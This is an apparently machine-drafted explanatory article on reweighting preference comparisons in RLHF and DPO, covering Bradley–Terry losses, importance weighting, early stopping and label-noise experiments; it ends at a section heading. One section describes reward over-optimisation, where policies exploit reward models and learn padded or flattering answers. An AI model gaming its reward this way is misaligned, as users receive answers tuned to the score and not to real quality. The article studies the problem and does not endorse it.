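# Reweighting Preference Data to Improve How Learned Human Preferences Generalise

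## How preferences are learned from comparisons, and what a weight changes

Preference learning is the stage of training in which developers fit a language model to people's choices between responses. A judge reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use tens or hundreds of thousands of these choices to make the model more likely to give the kind of response that judges pick. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely used because people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can define quality in a formula.

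Judges make mistakes, disagree with one another and tend to favour long or flattering answers, and a model with billions of parameters can fit all of this as well as the quality it should learn. One remedy is reweighting, in which the developer multiplies each comparison's contribution to training by a number, its weight, so that some comparisons count more than others and some do not count at all. The developer hopes the learned preferences will then generalise better to prompts and responses that no judge has seen.

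### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a record of which one the judge preferred. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, explains that many labelling interfaces ask how much better one response is, on a scale of five or eight grades, but developers commonly reduce the answer to a binary choice before training. This discards preference strength, meaning how strongly people prefer one response, which some weighting schemes try to restore. The "chosen" response is also only the better of the two, and both may be wrong.

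To turn choices into scores, developers use a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every response a score r, and the chance that a judge prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two options with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred, and an option that scores 2 higher than the other has an 88% probability. Adding the same constant to every score does not change these probabilities.

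A reward model is a neural network that supplies these scores. Developers typically take a language model and replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number. They then adjust its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Write g for the reward gap, the score of the preferred response minus the score of the other. The loss on one pair, the quantity that training pushes down, is

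loss = −log σ(g)

Giving each response a single score simplifies real preferences. According to the RLHF Book's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a set of lecture notes, real preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing, are sometimes circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A) and have several dimensions. This matters for weighting because the model may fit a correctly labelled pair badly when a single score per response can't capture the preference.

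### Two routes from pairs to a policy

The policy is the language model that writes the responses. In the older method, it generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The usual objective is the expected score minus a penalty, β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the model it started from. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used this method to build InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model.

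The second route does without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same penalised objective, whose best policy has a known form: the starting model's probability for each response, multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that expression for r gives

r(response) = β · log(policy probability / starting probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt

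Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the last term cancels in the reward gap. The gap then depends only on probabilities that the policy and the starting model can compute. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts this gap directly into −log σ(g) and trains the policy on preference pairs as if it were a classifier. The loss has the same form on both routes, so a weight enters it in the same place.

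### The ordinary loss already treats pairs unequally

Training moves the parameters along the gradient of the loss, and for one pair the gradient is

∇loss = −σ(−g) · ∇g

The term ∇g is the direction that widens the gap. The factor σ(−g) sets how hard the pair pulls in that direction.

| Reward gap g | Loss | Gradient factor σ(−g) |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 4.02 | 0.98 |
| −2 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
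| +2 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| +4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Suppose the model has learned a sound general pattern, and a judge clicked the wrong button on one pair. The model scores the better response 2 points higher, so the gap under the recorded label is −2 and the factor is 0.88. A correctly labelled pair with a gap of +2 has a factor of 0.12. The mislabelled pair therefore contributes about seven times as much to the gradient as the correctly labelled one, ignoring differences in ∇g.

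This unequal pull is useful because the model has little left to learn from pairs it already orders correctly. Rafailov and colleagues point out the same factor in the DPO gradient, and when they trained without it, the language model could degenerate. But the factor depends only on the gap, which can be the same for a mislabelled pair and a hard but instructive exception. Early in training, most gaps are near zero, so the factor is about one half for most pairs. Mislabelled pairs stand out only after the model has learned the pattern they contradict and before it has memorised them.

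### The weighted loss

Give pair i a weight wᵢ. The weighted loss and its gradient are

L = Σ wᵢ · [−log σ(gᵢ)] / Σ wᵢ

∇L = −Σ wᵢ · σ(−gᵢ) · ∇gᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Each pair's pull is now the product of the developer's weight and the factor from the loss. The mislabelled pair at −2 would need a weight of about 0.14 to pull only as hard as the good pair at +2. With a weight of 0.5, it would still pull almost four times as hard. Only relative weights matter, because dividing by Σ wᵢ cancels any constant that multiplies all the weights.

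Filtering, ordinary training and oversampling can all be described as giving weights to pairs. Filtering out a pair gives it weight zero, and ordinary training gives every pair weight one. Oversampling a pair by including three copies in the training set gives it weight three in the sum. A loss weight can take any of these values, or any value between or beyond them. Three copies contribute at separate points in training, with the model's parameters changing in between, whereas a loss weight of three makes a single contribution three times as large.

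Label smoothing and margin terms look similar but alter what the model aims at. With label smoothing, the developer treats each recorded choice as wrong with some small probability ε, and the loss becomes

−(1 − ε) · log σ(g) − ε · log σ(−g)

For a single pair, this loss is lowest at a finite gap of log((1 − ε)/ε), which is about 2.2 when ε is 0.1. The ordinary loss on a single pair keeps falling as the gap grows, and so does any positive multiple of it. A margin term replaces g with g − m, so the preferred response has to lead by an extra m before the pair's gradient becomes small. At a gap of 2, a margin of 2 raises the gradient factor from 0.12 back to 0.50.

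*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example in which this difference decides the outcome. Three options have true rewards 1, 0 and 0. The dataset contains a thousand comparisons of the first option with the second, and one of the first with the third. With probability 0.73, that single comparison favours the first option, and the fitted gap between options one and three goes to plus infinity. In the other case, which has probability 0.27, the gap goes to minus infinity and the third option gets the highest fitted reward.

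Reducing the weight of that lone comparison to 0.01 would slow the drift but not change where the third option's score ends up, since nothing else in the data constrains it. A weight of zero would leave the score undetermined. Instead of reweighting, Zhu and colleagues replace the recorded labels after each pass over the data with softer ones that blend in the model's own predictions, so the scores of rarely compared options barely move. A weight therefore controls how much a pair counts when other pairs pull the same parameters in different directions, but it has much less effect when no other pair does.

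### Effective sample size

Uneven weights have a price even when they point the right way. If a few pairs carry most of the weight, the estimate rests on those few, and their accidents no longer average out. The usual measure is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise estimate:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

If 100 of 1,000 pairs have weight 10 and the other 900 have weight 1, the weights sum to 1,900 and the squared weights sum to 10,000 + 900 = 10,900. The effective sample size is 1,900² / 10,900, or about 331. The 1,000 comparisons give only about as much precision as 331 equally weighted ones would, because a tenth of the pairs carries 53% of the weight.

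The formula comes from the variance of a weighted average and assumes that the examples are independent and equally noisy. For a neural network it is a rough guide. It also accounts only for precision, so if most of the 900 pairs were mislabelled, giving up two thirds of the nominal data could still be worthwhile. The same arithmetic applies to importance weights, which rescale examples by how much more likely they are in the target data than in the training data. These weights can become very uneven when the two sources differ a lot.

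### Three failures that reweighting might address

Writers on preference learning often use "overfitting" for several different problems, and a weighting scheme may help with only one of them.

Overfitting in the strict sense is a failure to generalise to new pairs from the same source as the training pairs. The model fits features of the training set that do not hold for new pairs, so the training loss keeps falling while the loss on held-out pairs rises. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, link this failure to familiar faults of chat models, such as padded answers and flattery, because the policy learns the accidental correlates of preference that the reward model has memorised.

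Error under distribution shift arises when a reward model is used on data that differ from its training data. Ouyang and colleagues measured a mild case by training reward models on four of five groups of labellers. Accuracy was 72.4% on labellers in the training groups and 69.6% on the group left out. Larger shifts do more harm. For the reward model benchmark *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained one policy by reinforcement learning against 17 reward models. Reward models that matched the policy in base model and training prompts brought it to about the level of a comparable DPO model, although their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. When either the base model or the prompts differed, results dropped significantly, and some of the benchmark's top scorers did little to improve the policy.

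Over-optimisation arises when a policy is trained to score highly on a reward model. The harder the policy is optimised, the more it produces responses that the reward model overrates. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this using a strong "gold" reward model in place of human judges. As the policy's KL divergence from its starting point grew, the gold score first rose, roughly with the square root of that divergence, and later fell while the trained reward model's score kept rising.

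DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but the same pattern occurs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related losses at seven settings of β. Quality, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the starting model, and the smallest model was affected most.

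More data raises the limit on the attainable gain, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a law in which the attainable gain grows with the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, small trained reward models and up to 300,000 comparisons. Under this law, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by only about a quarter. Aouad and colleagues do not study weights. If effective sample size could stand in for the number of comparisons, the fall from 1,000 to 331 in the example above would lower that limit by about 8%, which good weights might well make up for.

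Fresh comparisons can reduce both the shift and the over-optimisation. Wolf and Kirk (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied a cycle in which developers retrain the reward model on updated feedback and then optimise the policy again. Over-optimisation tended to shrink with each round, though the gains diminished. Weights, by contrast, can only change how much each existing pair counts.

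The three failures can share a cause. In the three-option example, one unlucky comparison both spoils the predictions for new pairs and leads the policy to choose the worst option. But each failure needs a different test. Held-out pairs from the same source reveal overfitting, pairs from a new source reveal errors under shift, and detecting over-optimisation requires training a policy and judging its output by other means. Good results on held-out pairs from the same source are weak evidence that the policy's output will be good. For DPO, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found little or no correlation between how accurately a model ordered preference pairs and how good its summaries were.

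### Repetition, batching and the number of passes

InstructGPT is an early case in which rearranging the data, without changing any labels, stopped the reward model from overfitting. To collect comparisons faster, Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each prompt produced between 6 and 36. At first the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted within a single pass.

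The pairs were far from independent. Each response appeared in K − 1 of them, so a single pass over the pairs could update the model on the same text up to eight times. The researchers then grouped all the comparisons from a prompt into one batch element and divided their loss by the number of pairs. The model now processed each response only once per pass, which saved computation. It also stopped overfitting, and its accuracy and loss on validation data both improved markedly.

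The division is a form of weighting. Each pair from a nine-response prompt gets weight 1/36 and each pair from a four-response prompt gets 1/6, so every prompt counts equally. If the pairs were simply added up, the nine-response prompt would count six times as much as the four-response one. However, the improvement came from the whole change, so we cannot tell how much of it came from the weights and how much from ending the repeated updates.

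Even with this arrangement, Ouyang and colleagues trained the reward model for a single pass, because further passes quickly worsened the validation loss. One pass became the standard choice, though recent practice is looser. Malik and colleagues varied the number of passes along with other settings, and eight of their eighteen best reward models were trained for two passes. Training for more than one pass did not inherently harm the policies that later learned from those models. *OSReward* (2026), which covers judge models for computer-using agents, reports a three-pass run in which the developers kept the checkpoint from the end of the first pass because performance levelled off there. With DPO, even one pass can be too many. In the 2024 experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, performance in the runs with the loosest KL constraint peaked after about a quarter of the data.

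The safe number of passes therefore depends on the model and the data, and developers have to find it by checking held-out results during training. Oversampling makes that check more important, because if a one-pass run includes ten copies of a pair, the model trains on that pair ten times.

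## Theory: when weights change the trained model

Weights matter most where fitting one pair makes the model fit another worse. But a large model trained for long enough can fit every pair, and the weights can then have no effect.

### Importance weighting

Statisticians use weights to correct for a sample that differs from the population they care about. Let x stand for a prompt with its two responses, p_train(x) for how often x occurs in the training data, and p_target(x) for how often it occurs where the model will be used. Let ℓ(x) be the model's average loss on x over the choices that judges make. Then

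target loss = Σ p_target(x) · ℓ(x) = Σ p_train(x) · [p_target(x) / p_train(x)] · ℓ(x)

The second step multiplies and divides by p_train(x), which gives an average over the training data. A developer can therefore estimate the loss on the target data from the training pairs alone, by multiplying each pair's loss by the ratio in brackets, its importance weight. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, set out this derivation and its assumption that the choice probabilities for a given x are the same in both settings. If the users' tastes differ from the labellers', the ratio corrects the mix of prompts but not the difference in taste.

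Suppose 90% of the training prompts are casual chat and 10% are coding questions, but users will send equal numbers of each. Chat pairs get weight 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and coding pairs get 0.5/0.1, or 5. In a set of 1,000 pairs, the 100 coding pairs carry half the total weight, and the effective sample size falls to 360.

The identity divides by p_train(x), so every kind of pair in the target data must have some chance of appearing in the training data. If the training set contains no medical prompts, no weighting of the other pairs can reproduce them. Having very few is almost as serious a problem. If medical prompts make up a tenth of the target data but only one of a thousand training pairs, that pair gets weight 100, and one judge's choice accounts for about a tenth of the total weight.

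This is the variance problem behind effective sample size. For bounded losses, *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) shows that the average squared weight controls the variance of the weighted loss. Kimura and Hino describe one remedy, which is to raise each ratio to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, the effective sample size in the chat-and-coding example rises from 360 to 800, but coding pairs carry 25% of the weight instead of the intended 50%. In practice, developers also have to estimate the ratio, and the estimates get much worse when the two sources differ a lot. If two known policies wrote the responses, developers can compute the ratio directly from the policies' probabilities.

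### When the model cannot represent the truth

Weighting can give an unbiased estimate of the target loss, but it is not always the best way to train. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed that the best weights depend on whether the model can represent the true probabilities. The density ratio is the best weight in large samples if the model can't represent them, while equal weights are best if it can. In samples of moderate size, the best weights lie between the two.

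In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) illustrate the first case with a straight line fitted to points from a curve. The line has to miss some of the points, and the weights determine which ones.

For the second case, Tian (2024) gives a short proof in *Lecture 3*. For any single x, the true probabilities give the lowest expected log loss. If one setting of the parameters produces the true probabilities for every x, that setting is best for every mix of x. Changing the mix with weights therefore doesn't change the best setting and only adds variance. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2024) strengthened this result in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation Is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* by showing that, for a broad class of parametric models and enough data, no method beats unweighted training by more than a constant factor in the worst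 case. When the model can't represent the truth, they found that weighted training is optimal in certain worst cases, provided the density ratio is bounded.

Ge and colleagues argue that today's large models are expressive enough to come close to the second case. Their argument is less convincing for preference learning, because a Bradley–Terry model gives each response a single score however many parameters it has. Suppose judges compare each pair of responses once and prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. With equal weights, the best fit gives all three responses the same score. If the developer halves the weight of the third comparison, the best fit scores A about 0.53 above B and B about 0.53 above C, and both results would be the same with a larger network.

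All of this assumes that the weight depends on the pair and not on the judge's choice. *TUR-DPO* (2026), which proposes a weighted form of DPO, states that fitting with the Bradley–Terry loss still recovers the true preference probabilities, given enough data, if the weights are independent of the label given the pair. Suppose judges pick A over B 70% of the time, and a developer gives votes for A weight 1 and votes for B weight 0.5. The fitted probability becomes 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.15), or 82%. Developers who reduce the weight of suspected errors break this condition on purpose. This helps if the suspicions are right, but if the minority votes were sincere, the model becomes overconfident in the majority view.

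### The effect fades as a network separates its training data

Neural networks can often fit every training label, which leaves no trade-off between examples for the weights to affect. Byrd and Lipton tested what weights do in this situation by training a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They tried 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. For each weighting, they trained the network from nine random starting points for 1,000 passes through the data.

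Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classed as dogs, but by the end they had no clear effect. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% agreement between random starting points under one weighting. This comparison somewhat favours the first figure, because each weighting's label was a majority vote over its nine runs. Even so, changing the relative weight by a factor of 65,536 seems to have mattered no more than changing the random starting point.

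In a variant directly relevant to noisy preference data, Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels in each class. The classes were no longer truly separable, but the network could still memorise every label, and the weights again had little effect on the final predictions.

The form of the log loss explains why. When the gap g is large, −log σ(g) is very close to e^(−g), and

w · e^(−g) = e^(−(g − log w))

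A weight of w therefore acts like a shift of log w in the gap. For a weight of 256, the shift is about 5.5, which matters when gaps are around 2 but hardly matters when they are in the hundreds. On separable data, the gaps keep growing because a model that already orders every pair correctly can always lower its loss by scaling up its parameters.

This also fits Byrd and Lipton's findings on regularisation, which restrains how closely a model fits its data. An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored some of the weights' effect. Dropout, which switches off random units during training but doesn't penalise large parameters, did not. In a residual network with batch normalisation, which rescales activations inside the network, the weights still had an effect after 1,000 passes, but the effect vanished without the normalisation. Byrd and Lipton could not fully explain that result.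 They also pointed out that practitioners would have to tune the L2 penalty to get the weighting they wanted.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave the pattern a mathematical footing. For a linear model on separable data, the direction of the parameters converges to the max-margin solution, the one that makes the smallest gap in the training set as large as possible for parameters of a fixed length. This holds for any weights between 1/M and M. After t steps, the distance from that solution is at most proportional to

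(log n + D + M) / (γ · log t)

where n is the number of examples, γ is the largest achievable margin, and D measures how far the weights are from concentrating on the examples that determine the boundary. The weights affect the numerator but not where training ends. Because the bound shrinks only with log t, halving it means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. On data that the model can't separate, Xu and colleagues found that the weights do determine part of the final solution.

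One proposal is to give more weight to examples near the decision boundary, since that speeds up convergence. On noisy preference data, this could make the model memorise mislabelled pairs sooner, because those pairs have the smallest gaps once the model has learned the general pattern.

Xu and colleagues also bound the error of a neural network on the target data. One term in the bound grows with the mismatch between training and target data, and is proportional to one over the square root of the effective sample size under importance weights. That term depends on the two data sources, so the developer can't remove it by choosing different training weights.

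### Why the weights drop out

In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) extended the negative result to schemes that change the weights during training, including those that keep raising the weight of whichever group has the highest loss. ERM (empirical risk minimisation) is ordinary unweighted training.

The argument is simplest for a linear model with more parameters than examples and a squared loss. Each training step adds a multiple of each example's feature vector to the parameters. The weights change only these multiples, so the total change in the parameters is always a linear combination of the feature vectors. If the feature vectors are linearly independent, exactly one point reachable in this way fits every target, so any weighting scheme that drives the training error to zero must end there. Zhai and colleagues prove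 that the error does go to zero if every weight settles at a positive value and the learning rate is small enough.

Take two preference pairs described by the differences between the features of their two responses, (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). Suppose training aims for a reward gap of 1 on both, and the parameters start at zero. Every reachable point has the form a·(1, 1, 0) + b·(1, 0, 1). Fitting both targets requires 2a + b = 1 and a + 2b = 1, so a and b are both 1/3 and the parameters end at (2/3, 1/3, 1/3). The weights appear nowhere in this calculation, though they do show up on the way, as these results for a learning rate of 0.5 illustrate:

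| Training steps | Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) | (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) |
| 10 | (0.60, 0.41, 0.19) | (0.67, 0.33, 0.33) |
| 50 | (0.66, 0.34, 0.33) | (0.67, 0.33, 0.33) |
| Limit | (0.67, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.67, 0.33, 0.33) |

After one step, the uneven weights make the second feature look nine times as valuable as the third. After 50 steps, the two look nearly equally valuable. Zhai and colleagues ran a similar check with a 784-parameter linear model on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Unweighted training, importance weighting and a scheme that adapts its group weights all converged to the same parameters.

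The result carries over to very wide neural networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. With a squared loss, the difference between the weighted and unweighted networks' outputs shrinks towards zero as the width grows. An L2 penalty breaks the exact equivalence, but if the penalised network still gets its training error below ε, its outputs differ from those of the unweighted network by an amount of order √ε. The weights can therefore change the outputs substantially only if the penalty noticeably worsens the fit to the training data.

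The results are narrower for the log loss, which reward models and DPO use. Zhai and colleagues prove that linear models converge to the max-margin solution whatever the positive weights. Their proof for wide networks requires an L2 penalty, because without one the parameters grow without limit and the linear approximation no longer holds. An ordinary reward model has no such penalty, so the theorem doesn't cover it, and the evidence on how weights affect it comes from experiments like Byrd and Lipton's.

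Changing the loss can make the final solution depend on the weights again. Zhai and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this happens for linear classifiers when the loss has a polynomial tail instead of an exponential one. An additive margin, such as the m in g − m, does not restore this dependence in the limit, because it is another fixed shift in a gap that keeps growing.

### When the labels conflict

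The theorem requires linearly independent feature vectors, and contradictory labels can break that condition. Suppose two pairs have the same single feature difference, 1, but one has a target gap of +1 and the other of −1. No parameter θ fits both. The weighted squared loss, w₁(θ − 1)² + w₂(θ + 1)², is lowest at

θ = (w₁ − w₂) / (w₁ + w₂)

θ is 0 with equal weights and 0.8 with weights of 9 and 1, however long training lasts. Under the log loss, θ is log(w₁/w₂) instead, which is about 2.2 for the same weights.

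In real data, two pairs that disagree about some general quality usually differ in other ways too. If each pair has a small feature of its own, the differences become (1, 0.1, 0) and (1, 0, 0.1), which are linearly independent, with the targets still +1 and −1. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the shared parameter first settles near 0.8, as it would without the small features. Then, several hundred times more slowly, the model learns to tell the pairs apart by their small features, and its parameters end at (0, 10, −10) whatever the weights. It has then memorised both labels, and the shared quality has no effect on its output.

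Weights can therefore influence the general pattern that the model learns before it memorises the exceptions, but they do not prevent that memorisation in a long training run.

### Why weights help early in training

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, studied this earlier period. They trained a small convolutional network on four classes of handwritten digits from MNIST, two with 100 images each and two with only 10. Without weights, the network could tell the two common classes apart by step 40, common classes from rare ones by step 150, and the two rare classes apart only at step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class size, it learned all of these distinctions by about step 70. Accuracy on test images of the rare classes also rose much earlier.

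To explain this, Zhao and Thrampoulidis analysed a simplified model in which each example's internal representation is free to move. The model learns strong patterns in the labels first, and a pattern is stronger when more examples share it. If the common classes are R times as large as the rare ones, the delay between the first and last distinctions, as a fraction of the time taken to learn the first, is

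√R − 1 without weights, and √2 · √(R + 1) / (√R + 1) − 1 with them

For R = 10, the delay is 216% without weights and 13% with them. The weighted delay never exceeds 41%, however large R becomes. Training reaches the same solution with or without weights. These formulas use weights inversely proportional to the square root of class size, which are milder than those in the experiment.

The analysis uses a squared loss and covers only the training data, so it doesn't prove that the weighted model generalises better at the stopping point. The order of learning depended on which digits were rare, since zeros and ones are easier to tell apart than twos and threes. Weighting sped up learning of the rare classes in every combination tested.

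Stopping early keeps the weights effective, and it can also improve the model's calibration and reduce the number of examples it needs. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies high-dimensional logistic regression, which has the same loss as a linear Bradley–Terry model. It proves that stopping early gives well-calibrated probabilities, while the excess log loss grows without limit if training runs to convergence. Classifiers that fit every training label can also need exponentially many examples to reach a low error rate, where an early-stopped model needs only polynomially many.

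Zhai and colleagues are less optimistic that early stopping can make weights effective. They cite large comparisons on real applications in which reweighting methods did not significantly beat unweighted training, even with early stopping. Those methods mostly targeted shifts between groups or domains, so the comparisons don't show how well weights work against noisy labels.

### Which case fits preference learning

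Developers usually train reward models for only one or two passes over the data, which leaves little time for the effect of weights to fade. The closest parallel in Byrd and Lipton's work is an experiment in which they trained BERT, an early transformer language model, to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. Developers normally fine-tune BERT for three or four passes, but with the more extreme weights, the share of sentence pairs classed as paraphrases took over 100 passes to settle.

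The number of passes is only a proxy, though, because a large model may memorise its data in fewer passes. Accuracy on the training pairs is a more direct check. If a reward model still orders many pairs against their labels at the end of training, it is still fitting some pairs at the expense of others, and the weights can still matter. If it orders nearly all of them as labelled, the weights' influence may already be fading.

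Contradictory labels can also make weights matter, but only if the model can't memorise the contradiction. This is the case when two judges disagree about the same pair, or when the preferences among responses to one prompt form a cycle. Many datasets have few of either. In the InstructGPT data, for example, one labeller's ranking can't contain a cycle, because it puts the responses in a single order. Disagreements between labellers about different prompts look more like the example with the small extra features, where the weights matter only until the model memorises the labels.

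Low-rank fine-tuning can't be relied on to force a compromise between preference pairs. It freezes the original model and trains a small correction to each parameter matrix. A d × d matrix has d² parameters, while a correction of rank r has 2dr (*An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation of Large Models*, 2025). With d = 4,096 and r = 16, the correction has 131,072 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. A model with 200 such matrices would have 26 million trainable parameters, while the two main preference sets that Malik and colleagues used to train reward models contain 270,000 and 80,000 pairs. Parameter counts are a crude guide to what a network can memorise, but these give no reason to expect the corrections to be too small to fit every pair.

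Loss weights do affect the final solution when training updates only the model's last layer. A reward model's last layer might have a few thousand parameters, far fewer than the number of preference pairs, so it usually can't fit them all. *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) studies loss weights in this setting. It also cites earlier work in which larger models responded less to loss weights than smaller ones.

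Removing a pair works in every case, because the theorem requires positive weights. If the developer drops the second pair from the three-feature example, the parameters end at (0.5, 0.5, 0) instead of (2/3, 1/3, 1/3). Similarly, in Byrd and Lipton's image experiments, leaving out part of one class changed the final network's predictions, and weights meant to offset the resulting imbalance failed to do so. In a short run, a tiny weight can be nearly as good as removal. With weights of 0.999 and 0.001 and the same learning rate, the three-feature model quickly fits the first pair and then needs about 900 steps to close half the remaining distance to the shared endpoint.

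Importance weights can also help evaluate a model, however it was trained. The identity applies to a fixed model's loss on held-out pairs, so a developer can weight those pairs to resemble the target data and use the weighted loss to decide when to stop training. Kimura and Hino show that cross-validation with such weights gives an almost unbiased estimate of the target error when the ratios are correct. They also cite experiments in which importance-weighted estimates were consistently too low, so a small set of labelled pairs from the target data is still a safer guide.

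## Experiments with deliberately flipped labels

In real preference data nobody knows which labels are wrong, so researchers can't check whether low weights went to the right pairs. To make this possible, they add errors themselves by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in a known share of the pairs. They then train one model with weights and another without, and evaluate both in the same way, either on held-out pairs with their original labels or by having a gold reward model or a language-model judge score the models' responses. Because the researchers know which pairs they swapped, they can also compare the weights of flipped and unflipped pairs directly.

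In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured how much label noise harms preference training. They used an 11-billion-parameter gold reward model to label pairs of responses from a 770-million-parameter model, corrupted up to half of the labels, and trained the smaller model on the noisy data with DPO. At noise rates below 30%, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate against the starting model by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. At 45% noise, the trained model still won more than half of its comparisons. A larger β generally did not repair the damage, and more dropout made it worse.

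### Noise rates in real collections

Researchers often put the share of wrong preference labels at 20% to 40%, a range given by Gao and colleagues. Only one entry in their table of sources for this range concerns people. It gives 19% to 37% for crowd workers on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, and comes from a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues. The other entries, from 15% to about 41%, measure how often the labels from AI judges and reward models differ from a reference label, which is weak evidence of how often human labellers make mistakes.

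Newer estimates cover a much wider range. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels likely to be wrong, on five public datasets. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39% in Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. The last two figures probably overstate the errors. The HH-RLHF entry counts 321,600 samples, about twice the number of training pairs, which suggests that the tool scored each response separately. A good response can lose to a better one, so a label that looks wrong for a single response may be right for the pair. High figures may also reflect a weak model, since the predictions of a model that can't predict the labels at all will differ from about half of them.

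*Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) reports that a model-based quality score differed from human choices on about 32% of 5,200 pairs. On those pairs, training on labels from the score worked better than training on the human labels, so some of the human labels may have been mistakes. But all of these figures measure disagreement with some reference, so the true share of mistakes remains unknown.

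### Weighting a label by its chance of being right

If the flip rate is known, the model's own predictions can show which labels deserve suspicion. Let ε be the flip rate and p the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. Bayes' rule gives

chance that the label is correct = (1 − ε) · p / [(1 − ε) · p + ε · (1 − p)]

If 20% of labels are flipped and the model accurately gives response A a 95% chance of being better in each of 1,000 pairs, A is better in about 950 of them. Flipping turns 190 of these into votes for B. B is better in the other 50, and 40 of those keep their correct label, so 40 of the 230 votes for B are correct. When the model gives B a 5% chance of being better, a vote for B is therefore correct with probability 40/230, or about 0.17, which is a natural weight for the pair.

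| Model's probability for the recorded label | Weight | Gradient factor | Factor × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| 5% | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.17 |
| 33% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 95% | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Without weights, a pair whose label the model gives a 5% probability has 19 times as much influence on training as a pair at 95%. With weights, it has about 3.3 times as much. Pairs at around 33% then have the most influence, and pairs whose labels get a probability near zero have hardly any.

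*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) proves that weights in the right ratio can undo the effect of flipped labels on the best-fitting model. Suppose 90% of judges truly prefer A to B. A 20% flip rate lowers the recorded share to 74%, which is what an unweighted model would learn. Bayes' rule gives votes for A a weight of 0.97 and votes for B a weight of 0.31, which brings the weighted share back to 90%. But calculating these weights requires the true share. Training has to use the model's current estimate instead, so the weights can be no better than that estimate.

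The same rule suppresses correct labels to which the model gives a low probability. The 40 correct votes for B get weight 0.17, the same as the 190 errors. Or suppose a model has learned that judges favour thorough answers, and a pharmacist picks a two-line reply because the longer one recommends a dangerous dose. If the model gives this choice a 5% chance, the pair keeps only about a sixth of its influence, even though it may be the only example of this exception in the dataset.

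The rule can also stop a model from correcting its mistakes. If B were really better in 500 of the 1,000 pairs, 400 of the 500 votes for B would be correct. A model that was still 95% sure of A would give each of those correct votes a weight of 0.17.

### Robust DPO and Dr. DPO

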